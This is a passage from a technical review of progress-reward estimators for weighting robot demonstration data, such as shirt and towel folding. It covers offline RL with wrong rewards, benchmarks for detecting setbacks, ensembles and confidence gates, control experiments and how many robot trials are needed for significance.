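For offline reinforcement learning, Cao and colleagues used recordings of a cloned policy inserting a star-shaped piece and moving tubes from a box to a rack. The reward models had no reward labels from either task. Each model scored the same recordings, and the researchers used its scores to train a critic with implicit Q-learning. The critic then guided the policy updates.

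| Task | Recordings | Trials | Grana | Best competing reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star insertion | 50 | 20 | 65.0% | 50.0% |
| Tube transfer | 45 | 12 | 66.7% | 41.7% |

Grana's lead is again three successes on each task. Cao and colleagues also measured progress error on 50 unseen tasks for four of the reward models, and among these, models with lower error always had equal or higher policy success. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since it covers only four models. It also doesn't show which errors matter, because a model with a lower average error usually differs from the others in many other ways.

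### When wrong rewards do little harm

Some results in offline reinforcement learning suggest that reward errors matter much less than these comparisons imply. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the true rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. They trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms. Many policies trained on wrong rewards still performed well, and some outperformed those trained on the true rewards.

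The proposed explanation is that offline algorithms are often pessimistic, meaning they assign low values to actions that may lead to states outside the data. The policy therefore learns to stay in familiar states over the long term, whatever the recorded rewards are. This is good behavior if the data collection favored good runs. In one simulated task, a hopping robot's recording ends when it falls, so a policy that stays within the data also keeps the robot upright.

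The tolerance disappears when the data lack this bias. On a running task where every recording lasts exactly 1,000 steps, policies trained with wrong rewards usually did no better than behavior cloning. On datasets with many kinds of behavior, they also did worse than policies trained with the true rewards, because a policy can stay within such data in many ways, some of them poor.

Li and colleagues also tested 15 simulated manipulation tasks. Each dataset had 10 runs from a scripted controller and 100 from the same controller with added noise. With any of the wrong rewards, two explicitly pessimistic algorithms generally matched or beat cloning. Implicit Q-learning, which both Liang and colleagues and Cao and colleagues used, gradually performed worse as the rewards became less accurate, but often stayed close to cloning.

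Most progress weighting doesn't have this protection. Behavior cloning only decides which recorded action to copy at each step, and Li and colleagues point out that choosing familiar actions one at a time doesn't guarantee staying in familiar states. With constant or random scores, the ideal policy would still back off at the loose corner 30% of the time, as in plain cloning. With the true advantages reversed, it would back off only about 5% of the time.

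Shirt-folding data also seem to have the wrong bias. Longer recordings tend to contain more stalls and retries, whereas in the hopping data longer recordings are better because the robot hasn't fallen. A robot can hover over a shirt for a long time while its policy receives only images like those in its training data.

Deleting data also affects pessimistic algorithms and cloning differently. A pessimistic algorithm learns to avoid states that are missing from the data, while cloning gives the policy no training signal about them. In a separate safety benchmark, Li and colleagues removed every recorded step with a safety cost and ran ordinary pessimistic algorithms on the rest. The resulting policies usually had low safety costs, except in one group of tasks.

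One kind of progress reward is safe in theory even with a poor estimator. It adds $\gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$, the discounted progress at the next state minus the progress at the current one, to a correct reward for success. As with undiscounted gains, the intermediate predictions cancel over a run of $T$ steps, leaving $\gamma^T\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0)$. In a task without a fixed end, the first term shrinks to zero, so the added reward changes the total of every policy from the same starting state by the same amount. Li and colleagues include such rewards among the cases their theory covers. A method that uses each gain directly as a weight lacks this protection because it neither has a correct success reward nor plans over the whole task.

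The few later tests with wrong rewards mostly have other purposes. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same three wrong rewards to check datasets, because a dataset is unsuitable for comparing reward-learning methods if wrong rewards also work well on it. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) reports a similar result for language models that improve by using their earlier attempts and rewards. Random rewards worked about as well as true ones, and even with reversed rewards the models did well above random sampling. Those models receive the rewards as input, so the result is only weak evidence of how a weighted loss behaves.

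No published experiment seems to have added known errors to progress weights and measured the effect on the trained policy. The closest experiment for filtering is Yu and colleagues' random selection of chunks, which acts as a filter with no information. A real estimator may instead consistently remove one necessary action.

*PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests an earlier step, how random image noise affects reward models' scores. The average accuracy of VLAC, one of these models, fell from 0.71 without noise to 0.69 at a noise level of 0.05 and 0.66 at 0.10. A policy experiment would also have to vary which actions get the wrong scores, because the same average error could leave the regrasps intact or remove them all.

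## Checking the estimator and the weights

A curator can find many estimator errors before training a policy. This requires recordings that weren't used to train the estimator, including failed attempts, and some human labels showing where things went wrong. Other errors appear only when the trained policy runs on the robot, and most experiments have too few runs to tell whether an improvement came from a better estimator or from luck.

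### Held-out demonstrations and robot runs

An estimator shouldn't score episodes it was trained on, because it may have memorized their elapsed-time labels. If the curator needs every episode for training, they can train one estimator on half of the episodes and use it to score the other half, then train a second estimator with the halves swapped. Each episode has to stay entirely in one half, because its neighboring frames are nearly identical.

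A low error on held-out demonstrations doesn't show that an estimator can detect setbacks, because clean demonstrations contain few of them. Chen and colleagues trained SARM partly on rewound clips, in which some of the video plays backwards and the progress label falls. They then retrained it without those clips and tested both versions on demonstrations and on 36 robot runs per task.

| Task | Rewound clips | Squared error on demonstrations | Robot runs sorted correctly | Rollout score |
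|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts | Yes | 0.009 | 35 of 36 | 0.94 |
| Folding T-shirts | No | 0.008 | 30 of 36 | 0.67 |
| Unloading dishes | Yes | 0.013 | 30 of 36 | 0.67 |
| Unloading dishes | No | 0.013 | 27 of 36 | 0.50 |

The rewound clips help on robot runs in both tasks, although they appear useless or slightly harmful when judged by the demonstrations alone. Without them, SARM still recognized all 12 successful shirt runs but misjudged six of the 24 others. Chen and colleagues describe that version as too optimistic about failures.

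The rollout score is the number of runs sorted correctly minus the number sorted wrongly, divided by 36:

$$\rho = \frac{35 - 1}{36} = 0.94, \qquad \rho = \frac{30 - 6}{36} = 0.67$$

A perfect estimator scores 1, and one that sorts half the runs correctly scores 0. The runs include 12 successes, 12 partial successes and 12 failures, so an estimator that labels every run a success scores −0.33.

The test sorts runs using only the predicted progress curve. A run counts as a success if the curve ends above 0.8 and averages more than 0.6 over the last third. The test splits the unsuccessful runs at the median of their average progress, with the upper half labeled partial successes and the lower half failures. This split checks whether the estimator ranks the unsuccessful runs correctly, but not whether a predicted progress of 0.5 means the task is half done.

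The shirt result is less certain than the scores suggest. Both versions were tested on the same 36 runs, so at best the rewound clips fixed five errors and caused none, which gives a p-value of 0.06 in an exact paired test. The dish result is in the same direction, which makes the finding more believable.

### Does predicted progress fall when something goes wrong?

The rollout score evaluates whole runs, but the weights depend on changes within about a second. *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* tests estimators at both timescales, comparing four learned estimators with its own graph on four precision tasks, including inserting a memory stick and tightening small screws.

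The first measure is the success–failure gap, the average final progress of successful runs minus that of failed runs. The second is the share of 100 short windows in which predicted progress falls by more than a fixed amount. In each window, the robot visibly moves away from completion, for example by losing its alignment with a socket. An annotator marked the windows from the video before any estimator had scored them.

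| Estimator | Success–failure gap | Marked deviations with a drop | Successes recognized | Failures recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | 0.003 | 0% | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| SARM | 0.24 | 48% | 26 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 0.29 | 59% | 29 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Robometer | 0.159 | 69% | 30 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Graph | 0.97 | 92% | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

The success and failure counts are averages over the four tasks. Robometer detects more deviations than the other learned estimators, but it classifies 24 of 30 failed runs as successes. The deviation share matters more for weighting. It should be read together with a false-alarm rate, the share of productive windows in which estimated progress also falls, because a jittery estimator could otherwise pass simply because its estimates fall everywhere.

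The graph's row isn't a fair comparison, because the graph contained the evaluation runs and recorded which of them had succeeded. A successful run ends at a point whose remaining distance is zero by definition, so its final progress is automatically 1. SARM, on the other hand, ran without stage labels, which removes the main feature of its design.

A separate, stricter test used screw tightening. The graph contained only 100 successful demonstrations, and each new run was added temporarily with its outcome hidden. The 18 successful runs ended at an average progress of 0.88 and the 17 failed runs at 0. The graph misclassified two successes and no failures.

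But the failed runs also averaged only 0.02 progress over their whole length, and just 13% of their states had any path to success in the graph. Failed runs usually contain some useful work at the start, so their low scores may be due more to unfamiliar states than to mistakes. A good recovery from an unfamiliar state would probably get a zero weight too, at least until the curator adds similar runs to the graph.

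The policies trained with the graph's weights had the highest final success rate on all four tasks, ahead of unweighted training, AWR and RA-BC, and reached 91% after a few rounds of collecting runs and retraining. On the task of installing a graphics card, three robot models succeeded in 92%, 93% and 35% of runs after three rounds, compared with 63%, 55% and 14% for unweighted training. These gains support weighting by progress, but they provide little evidence about learned estimators, because the graph was used in place of one.

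Human takeovers can supply similar marks without an annotator, because an operator usually takes over when the robot is about to fail. *STEAM* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used 20 such recordings to test an estimator that compares two images taken 1.6 seconds apart. The estimator predicts how long an expert would need to get from the first to the second, so a chunk scores well if it shows more progress than an expert would make in 1.6 seconds. The test measures how often a frame from 10 to 12 seconds after the takeover scores higher than one from shortly before it, which would be 50% of the time by chance.

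| Estimator | Later frame scores higher |
|---|---|
| STEAM | 78.8% |
| TimeRewarder | 65.1% |
| ReWiND | 53.3% |
| RECAP | 48.3% |
| Robometer | 45.5% |

Robometer does worse than guessing here, although it was the best of the learned estimators at detecting deviations in the assembly tasks. For those tasks it had been fine-tuned on each one, while Liu and colleagues used the released version and passed its rewards through a separately trained value model. An estimator's published scores therefore may not carry over to a new task or pipeline. A model could also pass the takeover test merely by detecting smoother movement, because a human controls the robot in the later frames.

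*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a larger benchmark, ReSTEP. It contains 3,156 recordings, about 15.7 hours, of a robot handling parcels and scanning medicine bottles. Annotators marked the stages and the exact frames of errors such as empty grasps. The progress label falls during each error, then rises until the stage ends.

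The benchmark comes with a new estimator, REMORA, which keeps a running memory of camera observations. It predicts a probability for each of 201 progress levels. If the distribution has several peaks, REMORA picks the one closest to its previous estimate, which prevents sudden jumps between stages. SARM, trained on the same labels, serves as a comparison.

| Task | Estimator | Average error | Rank correlation with labels | Jitter |
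|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels | REMORA | 0.011 | 0.999 | 0.004 |
| Parcels | SARM | 0.018 | 0.988 | 0.013 |
| Bottles | REMORA | 0.033 | 0.959 | 0.006 |
| Bottles | SARM | 0.035 | 0.978 | 0.017 |

Jitter here is the average change in slope from one frame to the next. On the bottle task, where most of the errors occur, the two estimators are about equally accurate and SARM ranks the frames better. REMORA's clear advantage is smoothness, which matters for weights. If the jitter is independent between frames and follows a bell curve, it adds a typical error of about 0.012 to SARM's one-second gains and 0.004 to REMORA's. An average bottle episode lasts 19 seconds, so one second of steady work raises progress by about 0.05.

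However, an estimator can easily produce smooth estimates by ignoring errors, and whole-episode averages would hardly reveal this. In the test set, only 25 of the 120 bottle episodes and one of the 196 parcel episodes contain a mistake. Marked errors cover about 3% of the annotated bottle frames. The share of error intervals in which estimated progress falls would be a more useful number for weighting, and it is easy to compute from ReSTEP's error marks. Every recording ends in success, so the benchmark can't test how an estimator handles failed runs. Wang and colleagues leave policy training with these estimates to future work.

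### Ensembles and confidence gates

Some estimators also indicate when their scores may be unreliable. STEAM trains three networks on the same data from different random starting points and uses the lowest of their three scores. These scores tend to be similar for familiar images and differ for unfamiliar ones, so taking the minimum mainly lowers the scores of unfamiliar chunks. In one towel-folding run, the robot had to retry the last fold. One network's score stayed near +1 throughout the retry, but the minimum fell below −0.5.

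The resulting policy folded towels in 72.7% of trials with one network, 92.3% with three, and 90.9% with five. The smallest counts that fit the first two percentages are 8 of 11 and 12 of 13. If those are the real counts, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.30, so the improvement from one network to three could easily be due to chance. The evidence for STEAM as a whole is stronger, because it had the highest success rate on all four of its main tasks, averaging 83.5% against 58.8% for the best competing reward.

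An ensemble helps less when its members make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three networks misses 20% of setbacks. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same setback only 0.8% of the time, but if they all miss the same setbacks, the ensemble still misses 20%. Networks that share labels and camera views will share many errors, such as treating a necessary regrasp as a setback.

Taking the minimum also makes false alarms more common. If each network wrongly gives a low score to 10% of good chunks, independently of the others, the minimum is wrongly low for 27% of them. STEAM reduces this problem by ranking chunks instead of using a fixed threshold. It labels the top 80% of demonstration frames and the top 30% of other frames as good, so lowering every score equally doesn't change the labels.

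STEAM breaks the rule about held-out data, because it scores the same demonstrations it learned from. A network that had memorized them would only rank the episodes by duration. STEAM's network doesn't seem to have memorized much. In one expert recording of clearing a table, the score fell to around −0.9 when an arm paused for about seven seconds, although the training labels count that time as progress.

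*RARM* uses a confidence gate. It compares a five-frame clip of the robot's run with every clip from one successful demonstration and reads the progress from the best match. To set the gate, it first compares the demonstration with itself. If $m_j$ is the strongest match that clip $j$ gets there, a new clip must have a match score of at least

$$\delta_j = m_j - 0.5$$

If a match doesn't meet the clip's threshold, the progress estimate stays where it was. A separate threshold for each clip is useful because distinctive movements get stronger matches than uneventful ones.

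In one pair of cloth-folding runs, the failed run earned half as much total reward as the successful one with the gate, and 89% more without it. The effect is large, but it comes from a single pair. In online reinforcement learning on real robots, the full method folded clothes in 25 of 30 trials, compared with 9 of 30 for Robometer's reward.

The same gate would cause problems for recorded data, because its progress estimate never falls and it gives a reward only when progress exceeds the previous maximum. In the five seconds of shirt folding, the drop would look like a stall, and the recovery would get no reward because it only brings progress back to 0.45. A curator could keep the confidence test but remove the rule that progress never falls. Chunks that fail the test would then get an average weight, or go to a person for review, instead of counting as zero progress.

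### Control runs that isolate the estimator

A weighted policy can beat plain cloning even if the estimator measures only duration. Weighting changes the amount of data, tends to favor short episodes, and gives some chunks more weight than others. Each control run keeps one of these changes but removes the estimator's information.

| Control | What stays the same | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random filter at equal retention | Number of chunks | Whether the scores select better than chance |
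| Shortest episodes at equal retention | Number of chunks, preference for speed | Whether the estimator adds anything to a clock |
| Weights shuffled within each episode | Average weight of each episode | Whether it matters which moments get the weight |
| Weights shuffled across the dataset | Overall spread of the weights | Whether uneven weights have an effect by themselves |

Shuffling the weights across the whole dataset makes them independent of the actions, so the ideal policy is the same as in plain cloning. Any difference from a plainly cloned policy must come from noisier training or chance. Shuffling the weights within each episode is more informative. If the resulting policy performs as well as one trained with the real weights, the estimator is only identifying good episodes, which a simpler method could probably do.

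Published experiments rarely include the full set of controls. WARP-BC's simulation included a random filter that kept the same amount of data. Chen and colleagues did not train a policy with random or shuffled weights. They did train one on short episodes, but it had only a tenth of the data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of duration.

STEAM includes a control with nearly uninformative scores. With only two bins for the predicted time, the networks can distinguish forward from backward but not fast from slow. The policy then folded towels in 27.3% of trials, compared with 92.3% for the usual 32 bins. Those percentages are consistent with 3 of 11 and 12 of 13 trials, which would be a clear difference (p-value about 0.002). Plain cloning on the demonstrations reached 33.3%, so the extra data and the selection procedure did not help without informative scores.

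Every experiment should include a comparison with plain cloning on the same data, because the data may contain little that needs filtering out. On a simple pick-and-place task with 50 consistent demonstrations, STEAM's filtering did slightly worse than plain cloning, which succeeded 63.8% of the time. When the researchers added 594 of the robot's own runs, which contained more mistakes, the filtered policy reached 80%.

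The curator should also check the weights. One method is to draw 100 of the highest-weighted chunks and 100 with zero weight, mix them, and have someone label each video without seeing its weight. The curator then checks the labels for haste and scenes that only look finished among the high-weighted chunks, and for recoveries, regrasps and careful alignment among the zero-weighted ones. If 15 of the 100 zero-weighted chunks are useful, the share of useful chunks among all those with zero weight is probably between 9% and 23%.

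A random sample can miss rare but important states. To find them, the curator can group similar images and list the groups in which almost every chunk has zero weight. The policy has almost nothing to copy in these states, and wrongly rejecting one regrasp there can do more harm than rejecting a hundred chunks of ordinary folding.

Takeovers also allow an easy numerical check. In one assembly task, the graph method gave chunks just before a takeover 42% of the average weight of normal chunks. When the researchers removed the links between recordings, the figure rose to 102%, so the weights no longer distinguished approaching failure from normal work.

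### What the finished policy reveals

Rollouts show how the policy behaves after training on the weighted data, so they can reveal errors that the recordings couldn't. A person or a physical measurement has to judge the outcome, because the estimator that produced the weights may give high scores to the same bad behavior it wrongly favored in the demonstrations.

The estimator's predictions on these runs are still useful when compared with the real outcomes. Suppose a plainly cloned policy ends its runs at an average predicted progress of 0.60 and succeeds half the time, while the weighted policy ends at 0.85 but succeeds only 55% of the time. Predicted progress has risen sharply but the success rate has barely improved, which suggests that the weights have led the policy toward scenes where the estimator's predictions are too high. The failed runs that end with high predicted progress are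 the ones to inspect.

Stopping too early, such as putting away a half-folded shirt, is a common failure. Rushing is harder to notice because a faster policy is usually the goal. To check for it, the curator can compare the shirt at each change of stage with the shirt at the same point in the demonstrations. If the shirt is less flat when the policy starts folding, the policy has probably learned to skip careful work.

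Missing recoveries may not show up at all in a dozen ordinary trials, so it's better to provoke the problem. The tester can start the robot with a dropped shirt or push its arm aside in the middle of a run. *RARM* includes such a test in simulation, with policies trained online using different rewards:

| Reward | No push | 5 cm | 10 cm | 20 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARM | 95.6% | 90.9% | 78.9% | 48.2% |
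| Robometer | 48.8% | 40.5% | 34.7% | 23.7% |

The RARM policy succeeds more often than the other policy at every push distance, but it also succeeds much more often without a push. After a 20 cm push, both policies keep about half of their original success rate. RARM's advantage in recovery is clearer at 10 cm, where its policy keeps 83% of its original rate and the other keeps 71%. A recovery test should therefore report how much the disturbance lowers the success rate as well as the final rate.

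These runs can also help correct the errors they expose. The graph method adds new runs, including failures, to its graph after each round and recalculates all the weights. A learned estimator must be retrained with the corrected labels and checked again on runs it wasn't trained on.

### How many trials are enough?

Real-robot experiments often have 12 trials per policy, which is enough only for very large differences. In the T-shirt experiment, SARM's weights led to 10 successes in 12 trials from a flattened start, and ReWiND's led to 6. Fisher's exact test asks how often chance alone would divide the 16 successes at least this unevenly. There are 735,471 ways to choose which 16 of the 24 trials succeed. In 70,983 of them, the first policy gets at least 10. Counting the same imbalance in the other direction gives

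$$p = \frac{2 \times 70{,}983}{735{,}471} = 0.19$$

The other comparisons from that experiment, all after 40,000 training steps, work the same way:

| SARM's weights compared with | Start | Successes | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReWiND's weights | Flattened | 10 and 6 of 12 | 0.19 |
| ReWiND's weights | Crumpled | 8 and 3 of 12 | 0.10 |
| Short episodes only | Flattened | 10 and 7 of 12 | 0.37 |
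| Short episodes only | Crumpled | 8 and 0 of 12 | 0.001 |
| Plain cloning | Flattened | 10 and 1 of 12 | 0.0006 |

The advantage over plain cloning is clear, but the one over ReWiND's weights is convincing only when the results from both starts are combined. If one policy succeeds in 10 of 12 trials, the other must succeed in no more than 4 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

The number of trials needed depends on the true success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level, each policy needs roughly

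$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

trials. For success rates of 60% and 80%, this gives 79. Fisher's test is somewhat stricter and needs about 90. A 20-point difference takes more trials when both rates are near 50% and fewer when they are near 100%:

| True success rates | Trials per policy with Fisher's test |
|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | About 105 |
| 60% and 80% | About 90 |
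| 70% and 90% | About 70 |

An experiment with 12 trials per policy would detect a difference between 60% and 80% success only about 9% of the time, so a null result would be almost no evidence about whether a better estimator helps.

Running 90 trials of each of two policies, at up to five minutes per trial, takes up to 15 hours of robot time. Using the same starting positions for both policies, or measuring completion time or the number of finished stages, can reduce the number of trials needed. More trials can't make up for having only one training run per policy, because another random seed could change the result. To show that one estimator gives better weights than another, researchers would have to repeat the training several times with each.
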